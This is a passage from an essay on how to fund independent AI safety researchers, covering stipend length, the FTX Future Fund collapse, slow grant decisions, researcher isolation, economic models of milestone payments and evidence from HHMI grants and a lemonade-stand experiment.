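The results don't settle whether stipends work well, so their effects on recipients also deserve some weight. John Wentworth (2021), in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, called independent research an awesome job. He was 29, set his own research agenda and expected to make about $90,000 that year. Each grant application took him about a day, and he usually heard back within a month or so.

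At that rate, writing applications takes less than 1% of a researcher's working time on six-month grants. Preparing to apply takes longer. Wentworth recommended publishing one's ideas, the strategy behind them and the reasons for that strategy, since a newcomer without references has little else to show. He left his job as a data scientist in late 2018 and received his first grant about a year later, after trying several other things. He guessed that someone with his background who was set on alignment from the start would need only a few months. Those months still come before any stipend, so people without savings may not be able to afford them.

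Wentworth's experience was also unusually good. When he applied for $35,000 in 2021, four of the Long-Term Future Fund's six managers gave his proposal the highest possible score, according to the fund's *May 2021* (2021) grant report. A researcher with average scores would have had more reason to worry about the next grant.

Marius Hobbhahn wrote *Some advice on independent research* after about a year of doing such research alongside his doctorate. He had some great experiences, but he thought outcomes varied widely and worried that bad ones would discourage people. Hobbhahn later founded a research organisation, and Wentworth kept getting grants. People who gave up after one stipend are less likely to write guides, so published accounts probably make independent research sound easier than it is.

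Longer grants would give researchers more runway. Vanessa Kosoy had two years of support, with the LTFF paying half of her stipend and MIRI the other half, so neither funder could end her income alone. But longer grants also give funders less flexibility. Suppose a fund gives ten people $40,000 each for six months and then renews five of them, spending $600,000 over the year. Funding all ten for the full year would have cost $800,000, and the extra $200,000 would have gone to people the fund did not want to renew.

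There is a little evidence on whether longer grants change how people work. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Kyle Myers and Wei Yang Tham asked American academics how they would respond to hypothetical grants. Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks, but had no such effect on academics without tenure. Independent researchers have even less security than untenured academics. A twelve-month stipend would leave them less worried about rent than a six-month one, but it might not lead them to choose riskier projects.

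### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

A long grant protects a researcher only if the funder survives. The FTX Future Fund started in February 2022 with money from the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and expected to give away at least $100 million in its first year. That November, FTX could not repay its customers. Within days FTX had filed for bankruptcy and the fund's staff had resigned, warning that the fund would be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised.

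Researchers still waiting for promised money had to find another income, and those who had already been paid risked a clawback. In an American bankruptcy, the people winding up the company can sue to recover some of the payments it made beforehand and share the money among its creditors. Federal law lets them go back two years for certain transfers, a period that included all of the Future Fund's payments, and some state laws allow longer.

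The recipient has a defence against repayment if they acted in good faith and gave fair value in return. Someone who had sold FTX software could rely on this, but someone who had received an unconditional stipend would find it much harder, because they had promised nothing in exchange. A researcher could therefore have done all the work they planned, spent the money on rent and still have worried about repaying it.

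Among large recipients, the Alignment Research Center decided to return $1.25 million, and Effective Ventures, then the LTFF's sponsor, later agreed to pay about $27 million to settle the claims against it. A lone researcher with $30,000 was a much less attractive target for a lawsuit, which could have cost more than it recovered. But grantees could not be sure of that in November 2022, and the cautious ones had to leave money unspent while they waited for legal advice.

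The collapse also affected people who had never received money from FTX. More of them applied to the LTFF just as money for the field became scarcer. The fund's acceptance rate, including desk rejections, fell from 37.4% in the sixteen months to April 2023 to 19.3% in the following eleven. Its standard for funding was highest around September 2023, when its reserves were low, and had returned to roughly its early 2023 level by the following spring. A researcher whose grant ended in September therefore had a worse chance of renewal than one with equally good work whose grant ended six months later.

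Money from several funders would reduce this risk, but only if the funders have different donors. A funder could also keep enough cash in reserve to cover every grant it has promised. Neither precaution requires milestones, and milestones would not have helped here, because a bankrupt fund would still have owed money to researchers who had met all of them.

### Late decisions

The LTFF became slower as it grew. It made 34 grants in 2020 and 263 in the year to March 2023, while most of its managers worked on it part time. *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* gives a median response time of 29 days between January 2022 and April 2023, and a mean of 54 days over the fund's whole history, which suggests that a minority of applicants waited for months. Asya Bergal, who wrote *Reflections* when she stepped down as chair, accepted part of the blame and apologised to applicants.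 She said the FTX collapse had worsened the delays because it made each decision harder and its aftermath overwhelmed at least one manager.

In a response to the *EA Meta Funding Landscape Report*, EA Funds agreed that it was much slower than it wanted to be but said in its defence that other grantmakers were as slow or slower. If that is true, applicants have no faster funder to turn to.

A researcher who is still waiting for a renewal decision when the grant runs out may start looking for a job, and a good researcher will often find one. The funder may then approve a renewal for someone who has already taken a job.

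*Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect in American biomedical research. It studied university laboratories whose main grants from the National Institutes of Health were renewed but paid out more than 30 days late. It used tax and employment records to compare the staff of these laboratories with the staff of laboratories whose funding had continued without a break.

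When a laboratory depended on a single major grant, a late renewal made its staff about three percentage points more likely to have no job in the United States afterwards, an increase of 40%. About half of these people appear to have left the country permanently, and they published far less than before. Staff who continued working in the United States earned about 20% less than colleagues whose funding was never interrupted. The effects were largest for postdoctoral researchers, students and other junior staff.

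This evidence is much better than anything available on AI safety stipends, because it has a comparison group and doesn't rely on self-reports. It also isolates the harm caused by delay, since the laboratories eventually got their money. An independent researcher with one funder resembles a laboratory with one grant, but has no university to pay a salary in the meantime. Researchers who are software engineers, however, can often find well-paid work quickly and return to research later. The size of the effect may therefore be quite different, but there is little reason to expect independent researchers to be unaffected.

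In an earlier paper, *Science, Interrupted*, Tham found that laboratories cut their spending during such delays, but that those with other grants cut it less. This supports having more than one funder. It also suggests that funders who can't decide faster could help cheaply by paying an extra month or two of stipend to anyone whose renewal is overdue. For someone on $6,667 a month, two months would cost about $13,000, which the fund could deduct from the renewal if it approved one.

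Deciding faster would be better still. Bergal suggested hiring more managers or a full-time chair, going back to fixed rounds, or turning the fund into a group of independent regrantors. The grantmaking.ai round made its first payments within days of its deadline in 2026, which showed that small grants can be paid quickly. Nobody has yet compared its grantees' outcomes with those of people who had to wait.

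### Isolation and weak feedback

Independent researchers can lose months to a mistake that a colleague would have noticed quickly. In the *May 2021* report, the LTFF manager Adam Gleave said he applied a fairly high standard to long-term independent research because he thought it was hard to be productive in isolation. When his successors funded Mukobi's master's degree two years later, they thought it would involve less personal strain than independent research, because universities offer more social support and more safeguards for mental health.

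Feedback is hard to get even from people who work on the same problems. Wentworth reported that many experienced researchers ignore posts that don't look promising to them, partly because explaining what is wrong takes so much work. He advised newcomers to write to people directly and ask, which makes a response much more likely. That works for people willing to approach strangers, but a newcomer may not know which questions to ask.

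Isolation can also make it harder to get the next grant. A former LTFF manager commented under *Reflections* that managers were so short of time they relied heavily on their personal networks and on other people's impressions. Applicants they already knew of were therefore much more likely to get money. A researcher who spends a year in a city with no other safety researchers may produce good work and still have nobody to recommend it.

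Gleave supported giving Adam Shimi $60,000 for a year of alignment research, partly because Evan Hubinger, then a researcher at MIRI, was mentoring him for about an hour a week. Gleave thought this would provide some accountability and an independent perspective. It also helped that Shimi had a doctorate and wanted to join an organisation eventually. Mentoring at this rate takes only about 50 hours a year, and it gives the researcher regular criticism without putting the stipend at risk.

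Some evidence suggests that mentors help, but it comes from people who had one. In the 2025 MATS survey, 32 respondents credited the programme with improving their research or technical skills, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor. Kidd describes the alternative to MATS as junior researchers applying for funding, moving to a research hub and "hoping that a mentor responds to their emails". That is a fair description of an unmentored stipend, and a study comparing researchers on such stipends with MATS participants would be very useful. The closest available evidence comes from MATS alumni with earlier research experience, who generally told MATS that the programme had been significantly better than their other options.

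Mentors are also scarce. An experienced researcher who gives ten people an hour each per week has used a quarter of a 40-hour week before reading any of their work. A desk in a shared office is easier to provide, and may lead to the casual conversations that independent researchers miss. Funders already pay for desks, and MATS includes one in its programme, but nobody seems to have published a study of whether safety researchers produce more once they have one. Many researchers would probably think a desk worth a few hundred dollars a month for the company alone.

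### What funders don't find out

A funder that pays a six-month stipend in advance may hear nothing before the renewal application. By then the researcher has usually done about four months of work, which can be too little to distinguish a slow project from a failing one. First impressions are not very reliable either. Thomas-Walters cites one senior researcher's ratings of 60 junior safety researchers on a ten-point scale. The average rating barely changed over time, but individual ratings typically moved by more than a point. The two people who eventually did best had started out as "somewhat above average" and "below average".

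This uncertainty is an argument for giving short first stipends to more people and renewing them for those who do well. But early renewal decisions, like fellowship extensions, favour work with quick results. A funder could ask for a short conversation halfway through and promise not to cancel the current stipend whatever it hears. The funder would learn more, and the researcher could admit to a problem without losing the current stipend, though they might still be reluctant to do so that close to a renewal decision.

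Visible output is a poor guide to when to stop funding someone. When the LTFF renewed its support for Miles with $121,575, he had not released a video for about a year. Zhang and colleagues counted this against him, but the fund had been happy with his earlier work and went ahead. Miles later released a long video that Zhang thought was high quality, and in it Miles partly explained the gap. A stricter funder might have dropped him during that gap, but continuing to fund people through such gaps risks paying someone who never releases another video.

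Refusing a renewal can also be unpleasant, because the manager may know the researcher personally and knows that the decision will end their income. Sempere's reluctance to publish his assessments shows how uncomfortable people in a small field can be about saying that someone's project failed. This discomfort probably leads some funders to renew grants that they would not have made to a stranger.

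An exit grant could make it easier for a fund to refuse a renewal. Large foundations sometimes make a final payment to an organisation they stop supporting, and a fund could similarly pay individuals three more months of stipend while they look for work. Suppose a fund supports 20 researchers at $40,000 each for six months and declines to renew five of them. Three months' pay for those five would cost $100,000, enough for two and a half new stipends. There appears to be no study of whether exit grants make funders more willing to stop, and they would leave less money for new applicants. But renewing three weak projects out of kindness would cost $120,000, and the fund would face the same decision again six months later.

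## Why would a funder tie money to milestones?

A funder that pays a six-month stipend in advance has spent the money by the time it learns that the project has failed. If it ties payments to milestones, it can find out earlier and keep the remaining money. Milestones may also keep the researcher working on what the funder wanted to support. One arrangement doesn't always achieve both aims, because a progress check that gives the funder good information may be a poor basis for payment.

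Economists call the funder a principal, who pays, and the researcher an agent, who does the work and knows more about it. The funder can't be sure how able a newcomer is or see how hard she works. Often it can't tell how much progress she has made, since she may be the only person who understands her results.

Moral hazard is the risk that someone paid in advance works less, or on other things, because the payer cannot observe the work. Green and Taylor (2016), in *Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress*, give the example of a scientist who spends a grant on a pet project it does not cover. By that standard, Logan Smith's move from language-model tools to sparse autoencoders may have been a diversion of funds, although the LTFF counted the result among its successes.

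### The value of being able to stop

Suppose a project costs $60,000 and has a 20% chance of success, and the funder values a success at $250,000 and a failure at nothing. Assume for now that the researcher works equally hard whatever the funding terms, so the funder gains only information from a milestone.

If the funder pays for the whole project at once, it gets $250,000 one time in five, or $50,000 on average. It spends $60,000, so it loses $10,000 on average and should decline.

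Now suppose the funder pays $20,000, reviews the work, and pays the other $40,000 only if the project passes. A perfect review would pass exactly the projects that would succeed. The funder would then make the $40,000 payment one time in five, at an average cost of $8,000. Including the initial $20,000, it would spend an average of $28,000 for the same $50,000 benefit, a net gain of $22,000. The research is no more likely to succeed than before, so the whole improvement comes from not spending $40,000 on the four projects in five that would fail.

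But reviewers make mistakes, especially a third of the way through a project. Suppose they pass 70% of the projects that would succeed and 30% of those that would fail. Out of 100 projects, 14 of the 20 that would succeed pass, and so do 24 of the 80 that would fail. The funder spends $2 million on the initial payments and $1.52 million on continuing the 38 projects that pass. The 14 successes are worth $3.5 million, so the funder loses $20,000, or $200 per project. The review removes nearly all of the expected loss, but the project still isn't worth funding.

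With a more promising project, the same review does harm if the funder always follows its result. At a 40% chance of success, full funding costs $60,000 and has an expected benefit of $100,000, for a gain of $40,000. If the funder reviews 100 such projects, 28 of the 40 that would succeed pass, along with 18 of the 60 that would fail. The funder spends $2 million at the start and $1.84 million on the 46 that pass, and gets $7 million of benefit. That is a gain of $31,600 per project, $8,400 less than without a review.

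| Chance of success | Full funding | Perfect review | Imperfect review, always obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −$10,000 | $22,000 | −$200 |
| 40% | $40,000 | $64,000 | $31,600 |

In this case, a sensible funder would keep funding projects that fail the review. Of the 54 that fail, 12 (22%) would have succeeded. Continuing a project costs another $40,000 and gives a 22% chance of $250,000, which is worth about $55,600. The first $20,000 can't be recovered either way, so it doesn't affect the decision. Continuing all 54 recovers the missing $8,400 per project and brings the average net value back to $40,000. But the review then never changes what the funder does, so there is no reason to hold it.

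With these numbers, the imperfect review is useful only for projects whose initial chance of success is between about 20% and 31%. The funder should decline projects below that range and keep funding those above it regardless of what the reviewers find. Wolf (2018), in *Informative Milestones in Experimentation*, reached a similar result in a more complex model of two-stage projects. In his numerical examples, dividing a project into stages was more likely to be worthwhile when its initial chance of success was low.

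A funder that keeps funding projects after they fail a review also weakens the milestone as an incentive. A researcher who knows that the funder will still find her project worth continuing has little reason to fear missing the milestone. To motivate her, the funder has to commit in advance to stopping some projects that it would later prefer to continue.

### Deadlines that keep people working

Green and Taylor show why a funder might make such a commitment. They begin with a project that needs only one breakthrough. Everyone knows that the project is good and that the breakthrough will come eventually if the researcher keeps working. A funder who could watch her would keep paying until it came. But this funder can't watch her, and she can divert the money to her own use. She has no savings to pay a penalty with, and she cares only about money. The funder's best contract sets a deadline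 and offers a reward for success that shrinks as the deadline approaches.

Four quantities determine the length of the deadline: the rate at which breakthroughs arrive while she works (λ), the value of the breakthrough to the funder (Π), the running cost of the project (c) and what she gains by diverting the money (φ). The project is worth funding only if λΠ − c is greater than φ. If it is, the best deadline is

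T = (1/λ) × ln[(λΠ − c)/φ].

For example, suppose a breakthrough takes ten months of work on average, so λ is 0.1 per month. The result is worth $120,000, the project costs $5,000 a month, and the researcher would gain $2,000 a month by diverting the money. Each month of work then produces $12,000 of expected value, or $7,000 after costs. The best deadline is 10 × ln(3.5), or about twelve and a half months. The reward for success starts at about $45,000 and falls by $2,000 a month, reaching $20,000 at the deadline.

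About 29% of such projects reach the deadline unfinished, and the funder ends them even though another month of honest work would be worth more than it costs. A longer deadline would save some of them, but the funder would then have to offer a larger reward throughout, because the researcher could divert money for more months if she delayed.

Moral hazard makes funders impatient in other models too. In *The Financing of Innovation*, Bergemann and Hege study research whose prospects are uncertain and whose funds the entrepreneur can divert. They find that funding stops earlier than is efficient. According to *Optimal Project Management* (2026), a funder who can't observe effort tolerates less failure and chooses less ambitious projects than one who can. Terms that prevent shirking may therefore also make a funder lose good research.

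### Progress that only the researcher can see

Most research has more than one stage. A researcher might first find a sign of deception inside a small language model and then show that the same sign works in a large one. The funder can check the final demonstration, but perhaps only the researcher can tell whether the early finding is real. Green and Taylor extend their model to this situation, with a project that needs two breakthroughs in sequence. Only the researcher sees the first, but everyone can see when the project is complete.

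A single deadline now works badly. Suppose each stage again takes ten months on average. If a researcher has completed neither stage with two months left, her chance of finishing both is less than 2%. With one month left, it is about 0.5%. Halving the remaining time halves what she can gain by diverting the money but cuts her chance of success to roughly a quarter. As the deadline approaches, she gains more by giving up and spending the remaining money on something else.

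The funder might therefore ask for progress reports and stop funding anyone who has made no progress. But this gives researchers a reason to claim progress they haven't made. Green and Taylor cite a 2006 survey in which 86% of software practitioners said they had come across false reports, most often about estimates and project status.

One solution is to pay researchers to report honestly when they haven't made a breakthrough. If three months remain, a researcher in that position could gain $6,000 by diverting the money. The funder can offer her $6,000 to stop now, which leaves her no worse off for being honest and saves the funder $9,000 of the $15,000 the project would have cost. An exit grant could have the same effect.

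Green and Taylor find an arrangement that is better still for the funder, because it keeps a researcher working even if she hasn't yet succeeded. The funder guarantees support until a soft deadline and requires no reports before then. At the soft deadline, it asks whether she has made the early breakthrough. If she says yes, she gets a fairly short final deadline for the rest of the project. If she says no, she can continue on probation, but until she reports the breakthrough, the funder may end the project at any time by lottery. Once she reports it, she gets as much time to finish as if she had reported it at the soft deadline.

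She has good reason to tell the truth either way. If she has made progress, waiting to report it only exposes her to the lottery. If she hasn't, a false claim would leave her too little time to complete both stages. Green and Taylor also find that the funder gains from making reports slightly burdensome to submit, so a little paperwork can be useful even when a phone call would convey the same information.

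They know of no funder that ends grants by lottery. The closest real practice they mention is the deliberately vague threat, such as the National Institutes of Health's warning that a researcher whose report is extremely late may lose some funding. Under the model, a funder must also do more than ask for progress reports. It must be able to recognise the finished result and pay a reward for it, and it must keep its word about the lottery.

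If the funder also doesn't know whether the project is any good, reports may matter less. Li (2026), in *Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings*, studies a researcher who may privately discover conclusive evidence that her project is promising. With that evidence, she needs a smaller bonus to keep working because she expects to succeed. But if reporting it reduced her bonus, she would keep quiet. Li shows that the funder can do as well as possible by announcing a bonus for success at each date and ignoring reports. The bonuses rise during a research stage and then fall to a constant level. At that point, a researcher who has found nothing chooses to stop, while one with the evidence carries on.

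Li compares this with the National Institutes of Health, which uses progress reports to decide whether to continue a project but generally sets each year's amount at the start. His result depends on the evidence being conclusive or nearly so. In interpretability, a promising pattern in a model's activations often has several possible explanations, so a researcher can sincerely report progress and be wrong.

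Neither Green and Taylor's model nor Li's has the funder pay a researcher for claiming progress. In Green and Taylor's, a researcher who reports progress gets more certainty about how long she has. In Li's, which needs no reports, the funder pays only for success. Neither model supports releasing $10,000 whenever a researcher says she has reached a milestone, unless the funder can check the claim.

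Even when a funder can check that a milestone was reached, a researcher may gain by delaying it. In Wolf's model, everyone sees the early success, but the funder also judges how hard the project is by how long that success took. A researcher can secretly delay her work to make the project look harder than it is and get a larger reward for the next stage. The funder has to counter this by treating early successes more generously, for example by allowing more time afterwards. This works for a company negotiating one large contract, but few charities would want to calculate such terms for a six-month stipend.

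### Milestones and the work they miss

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains why home renovation contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, even though delays can make life miserable for the homeowner. The homeowner also wants the builder to be careful and give good advice, but can write only the completion date into the contract, not the care.

Their worker divides her time between two equally tiring activities. She will do a certain amount of work without any bonus and is happy to divide that time as her employer asks. The employer can measure only one of the activities, but the job is worthless if she spends no time on the other. Under these conditions the best contract is a fixed wage, even if she doesn't mind risk. Any bonus for the measured activity would make an hour on it more rewarding than an hour on the other, so she would spend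 all her time on it.

A researcher might willingly spend 25 hours a week looking for interpretable components in a model and another 15 trying to prove her own findings wrong. If a funder offers $500 for each component she documents, she earns nothing extra by trying to disprove them, so the funder may get a long list of components she never tested properly.

Few researchers would respond so completely, since most care about being right. The extreme result comes from assuming that hours are interchangeable. Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that rewarding the measured activity becomes more attractive when that activity makes the unmeasured one easier. A milestone requiring the researcher to publish code that someone else could run might have this effect, because preparing the code would expose some of her errors. The funder would do much worse with a target for the number of papers.

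A funder can also pay separately for work that is easy to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should put easily measured tasks in one job, with strong incentives, and the other tasks in a separate job, with weaker ones. For example, Marius Hobbhahn made small payments for programming on Inspect, which could reasonably have depended on working software. Because the software was paid for separately, this condition would not have pushed anyone doing open-ended research towards work that was easy to count.

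A third option is to limit what else the researcher does. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, employers have most reason to restrict outside work when they can't measure the work they are paying for. A stipend might therefore require her to work full time on research and turn down consulting. She would have fewer distractions, and the funder wouldn't have to price her results. But the requirement would be hard to enforce if she works alone at home.

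### Methods that usually fail at first

Holmstrom and Milgrom consider how a researcher divides her time. Manso (2011), in *Motivating Innovation*, asks whether she will try a new method at all. His researcher works for two periods, each of which ends in success or failure. In each period she can shirk, use a method whose chance of success everyone knows, or try a new one whose chance nobody knows. The funder sees only the results. The new method is less likely to succeed on the first attempt than the known one, but if it does succeed, it becomes the better choice:

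expected success of the new method < success of the known method < expected success of the new method after it has worked once.

Suppose the known method succeeds half the time. The new method has a 40% chance of being right, in which case it always works, and otherwise it never does. If the researcher uses the known method twice, she gets one success on average. If she tries the new method first, she has a 40% chance of two successes and a 60% chance of failing and returning to the known method, which then gives her half a success on average. Experimenting therefore averages 1.1 successes, so the funder should want her to do it.

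But a milestone at the end of the first period favours the known method, which gives her a 50% chance of meeting it, compared with 40% for the new one. If her next payment depends on the milestone, the known method is the safer choice, even though it produces less over the whole project.

To encourage experiments, Manso's funder pays no bonus for success in the first period but does pay for success in the second, even if the researcher failed at first and went back to the known method. The funder bases rewards mainly on results that indicate which method the researcher used. In the example, two successes in a row happen 40% of the time with the new method and 25% with the known one, so rewarding two successes in a row encourages experiments. If the new method were much less likely to work, an early failure could be the better sign that the researcher had tried it, and the funder might even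 do best to pay for that failure.

The threat of ending the grant discourages a researcher from doing nothing, but also from taking risks. Which effect matters more depends on what tempts her. Someone who finds new work unpleasant compared with routine work needs protection from early termination, while someone who is mainly tempted to shirk may need the threat. Feedback is essential to experimentation in Manso's model, because a researcher can't abandon a bad method until she knows it has failed. An interim review can therefore be valuable even if no money depends on it.

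Manso's argument gives only limited support to existing stipends. He finds that a series of short contracts can't match the best long one, and that short contracts make experimentation more expensive, and sometimes impossible, to encourage. A six-month stipend with a possible renewal is a short contract, so it gives a researcher much the same reason to be cautious as a milestone does. To follow Manso, a funder would have to promise support for long enough to outlast an early failure and also reward eventual success. Most stipends do neither, although a later prize or job offer can provide some of the reward.

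Manso assumes that the researcher doesn't mind risk but says that similar results hold if she does. Limiting the model to two possible outcomes is a bigger simplification. He acknowledges that if a new method could produce a spectacular early success, a funder might want to reward that too. Laboratory experiments and studies of real grants have since tested parts of the model.

### Making interim results look good

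Investors in young companies often release money in stages. Wolf cites a study in which about 73% of venture capital contracts did so. This lets investors abandon a company that disappoints, but the founder knows the review is coming. Cornelli and Yosha (2003) show in *Stage Financing and the Role of Convertible Securities* that the founder therefore has a reason to make short-term performance look better than it is (window dressing), so that the investor is less likely to pull out. In an earlier version, *Stage financing and the role of convertible debt* (1997), they concluded that the founder would always do this under a simple mixture of debt and shares.

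A researcher can do the same without inventing data, by reporting the two models on which her method worked and omitting the third, or by choosing an easy test shortly before the review. In the earlier example of a project with a 20% chance of success, a perfect review gained the funder $22,000. If researchers could make half of the failing projects look successful, the gain would drop to $6,000, because the funder would pay another $40,000 for each of them. If they could disguise every failure, the funder would learn nothing from the review and would be back to losing $10,000. Researchers would also have less time for research if they spent some of it making their projects look successful.

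Cornelli and Yosha's remedy is a convertible security, such as a loan that the investor can exchange for shares. If the founder exaggerates the company's performance, the investor becomes more likely to make the exchange and take a large part of the company, so the founder has less reason to exaggerate.

A charity that funds an independent researcher receives no shares in her work, so it can't use them to make exaggeration risky. It could instead ask her to publish all her runs, or have someone repeat an experiment before it renews her grant. Dropping milestones wouldn't remove the temptation to exaggerate, but she would face it only once per grant, when the funder decides whether to renew.

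### How well the models fit a small grant

These models describe some features of independent research well. Funders often can't judge a researcher's progress, and a researcher who has spent her stipend on rent can't pay it back. The models are less accurate about her motives. In Green and Taylor's model, the researcher gets no satisfaction from success. But many independent researchers have turned down better-paid work because they care about AI safety, and a good result also helps them get a job or another grant. They probably gain much less from diverting money than the model's researcher does. If the researcher in the one-stage example gained $200 a month from diverting money instead of $2,000, the best deadline would be almost three years away instead of about one. If the funder already trusts a researcher, moral hazard is a weak argument for frequent checks.

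The argument from information holds even if every researcher is honest and hard-working, but it depends on the size of the grant. For the earlier $60,000 project, with the imperfect review and a 25% chance of success, full funding gains $2,500 on average and funding with a review gains $7,750, so the review is worth $5,250 before its cost. Suppose an expert spends 20 hours on the review at $100 an hour, and the researcher, who lives on $5,000 a month, spends a week preparing for it. The review then costs about $3,150, leaving a modest benefit of $2,100.

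If the project were a quarter of the size, with a grant close to Manifund's average of $15,000, but took just as long to review, the review would be worth about $1,300 and cost more than twice that. If the project were ten times its original size, the review would be worth $52,500, and the funder could easily afford a better one. The review hours are only illustrative, but an expert may need almost as long to understand a small interpretability project as a large one.

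A funder can save money by checking something simpler, such as whether the researcher has published a dataset, which takes a few minutes. But publication is little indication of whether the project will succeed, and if payment depends on it, the researcher has a reason to publish the dataset before it is ready. The cheapest milestones to check are often the ones Holmstrom and Milgrom give most reason to distrust.

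The researcher also bears the risk of a wrong decision. In the 25% example, 60 projects out of 100 would fail the review, and seven or eight of those would have succeeded. A university might move a salaried employee to other work after a failed review, but an independent researcher loses her income. Some researchers would take a job rather than accept that risk. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the extra pay a cautious worker needs in return for uncertain income rises with the square of the amount at stake, so a funder that makes twice as much of her pay depend on the same uncertain measure has to offer four times as much compensation for the risk.

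The funder can bear this risk more easily because it has many grants and some of them will succeed. It could pay researchers whose projects it stops, but a small grant leaves little money for this. The $60,000 project has $2,100 to spare after the cost of the review. Since six projects in ten would stop, the funder could pay each of those researchers up to $3,500, or three weeks of living costs. At $3,500 each, it would have done just as well to fund the whole project at the start.

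## What happened when other research funders used milestones?

In the models, milestones gain a little on a $60,000 project and lose money on a $15,000 one, but the probabilities behind those results are invented. Economists have also studied real scientists and companies, as well as paid volunteers in a laboratory. The funders they studied differed in several ways at once, so milestones may not explain all of the differences in results.

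The length of a grant, the funder's tolerance of failure and payment by milestone are separate things. Tolerance of failure is how the funder treats someone whose early results are poor, and payment by milestone makes some of the money depend on an interim result. A funder can cancel a five-year grant after one bad review, or renew a six-month stipend for someone whose first idea didn't work. It can also set milestones, read the reports and pay regardless of the results.

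None of the main studies compares researchers who received the same amount of money over the same period and differed only in whether payments depended on milestones. The evidence on milestones therefore comes from studies of slightly different questions.

### Longer grants

Myers and Tham's *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023) isolates the effect of grant length better than a study of real grants easily could, because in real programmes better researchers tend to get longer grants. Myers and Tham offered academics imaginary grants of random size and length. According to Nature, the grants were worth $100,000 to $2 million and lasted two to ten years. Respondents had five ways to change their research in response, such as taking on a project with only a small chance of success or speeding up a current one.

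Longer grants made tenured professors, but not others, more willing to take risks. Longer grants and larger grants each made researchers less concerned with speed, which suggests that much of the racing in science is for money. These effects were small, according to the summary published by the Innovation Growth Lab, which collects trials of innovation policy. Researchers were also very unwilling to give up money in return for more time.

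The grants were imaginary, which is an obvious weakness. The durations also make the results harder to apply to independent researchers, because the shortest grant was two years, four times as long as a six-month stipend. Another six months could matter a great deal to someone who has only six, even if a third year may change little for someone who already has two.

*In Research, Time is as Important as Money* argues that the length of an R01, the main project grant of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), predicts its results at least as well as its size does. In 2015 the NIH awarded 5,467 of these grants, 80% of them for four or five years. Of the projects that had asked for five years, 31% got four years and less money.

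The two claims conflict less than they seem to, because the survey is about what researchers want and the NIH data are about what predicts their results. Reviewers probably shortened the projects they trusted least, which might have done worse even with a fifth year.

Mathematica's *National Science Foundation Report on Efficiency of Grant Size and Duration*, an older survey, asked scientists and institutions with grants from the foundation in 2001 what would help them. Their answers suggested that longer awards would improve continuity and prevent disruption. The respondents stood to gain from longer awards, but late renewals harmed biomedical laboratories, which makes their view plausible.

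### Freedom to fail

The best-known evidence for tolerating failure comes from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an American charity that supports leading biomedical scientists at their own universities. It appoints them for about five years at a time and lets them change direction. If it doesn't renew an appointment, it keeps paying for roughly two more years while the scientist looks for other funding. Scientists funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), by contrast, have to describe in advance what they will deliver, and a failed project hurts their chances of renewal.

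In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed in the mid-1990s with 393 who had won prestigious early-career prizes but depended on NIH funding. They gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the HHMI scientists, and compared how each group's output changed after the HHMI appointments.

HHMI scientists published about 39% more papers than would be expected from the comparison group, and almost twice as many papers in the most-cited 1%. They also published 35% more flops, meaning papers cited less than anything they had written before their appointment. Their research moved into newer topics. The increase in flops is the most persuasive part of the evidence, because if HHMI had merely picked people who were about to do well, there would be no obvious reason for their flops to increase too.

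We still can't tell from the study which part of HHMI's support made the difference. HHMI pays generously, and its name attracts good students and collaborators. Its committee may also have noticed promise that the weighting didn't account for. The length of funding probably explains only part of the result, because most NIH grants in 2015 lasted nearly as long as an HHMI appointment. If the same was true in the 1990s, the two funders differed more in how they treated scientists whose work went badly.

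The comparison between HHMI and the NIH provides little evidence about payment by milestone, because the NIH doesn't normally pay in return for results. HHMI's support has conditions too. Its scientists face a demanding review, but only after five years, by which time an early failure may have led to useful work.

### A lemonade stand with five ways of paying

In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, Ederer and Manso (2013) ran an experiment, which let them separate the effect of tolerance from the rest of the package. They recruited 379 people through a laboratory at Harvard Business School, most of whom ran a computerised lemonade stand for 20 rounds. In each round, players chose a location, a price, a colour and the amounts of lemon and sugar, then saw their profit and one piece of customer feedback.

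Players started with a letter from the previous manager, who had only ever sold in the business district and recommended selling sour green lemonade there at a high price. This worked fairly well, but the best strategy was to sell sweet pink lemonade cheaply near a school. A player who moved to the school without changing the recipe and price would do worse at first, so finding the best strategy meant accepting some bad rounds, much as a researcher does when trying an unfamiliar method.

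Ederer and Manso assigned players at random to different pay schemes. The second column of the table gives the nearest equivalent in grantmaking.

| Pay scheme | Nearest kind of grant | Players | Choices outside the business district, rounds 1–10 | Players at the school in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | Stipend with no later reward | 51 | 60% | 60% |
| Half of all profits | Payment for each result | 46 | 51% | 40% |
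| Half of the profits from rounds 11–20 | Stipend followed by a prize | 47 | 82% | About 80% |
| The same, but the game ends after round 10 if profits are too low | Go/no-go milestone | 71 | 47% | 45% |
| The same, with severance pay | Go/no-go milestone with an exit grant | 78 | 59% | 65% |

The scheme that paid nothing for the first ten rounds and a share of profits afterwards did best. It also cost the experimenters less per player than paying a fixed wage or a share of the profits from every round. This supports Manso's theory that a funder should tolerate early failure and reward later success.

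The fixed wage did worse because some players made little effort. Fixed-wage players spent 24 seconds on each decision, compared with about 30 seconds for players who earned a share of the profits. Only 55% kept careful records, compared with 82% in the most successful group. Players who earned half of all profits worked hard, but mostly at improving the old manager's recipe. They were less likely than fixed-wage players to end at the school, though that difference was only weakly significant.

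The fourth scheme is the most like a milestone. Adding a threat to end the game cut the share of early choices outside the business district from 82% to 47%. Cautious players reacted most strongly, which is a bad sign for researchers with no savings. In a questionnaire afterwards, players said the threat had made them concentrate on the business district.

Ederer and Manso point out that this result depends on where they set the threshold. A player needed 800 units of profit in the first ten rounds and could earn that without exploring. If players could have reached the threshold only by exploring, the threat might have had the opposite effect. A funder that asks for "one publishable result by month three" may unknowingly be setting a threshold that researchers can meet without exploring.

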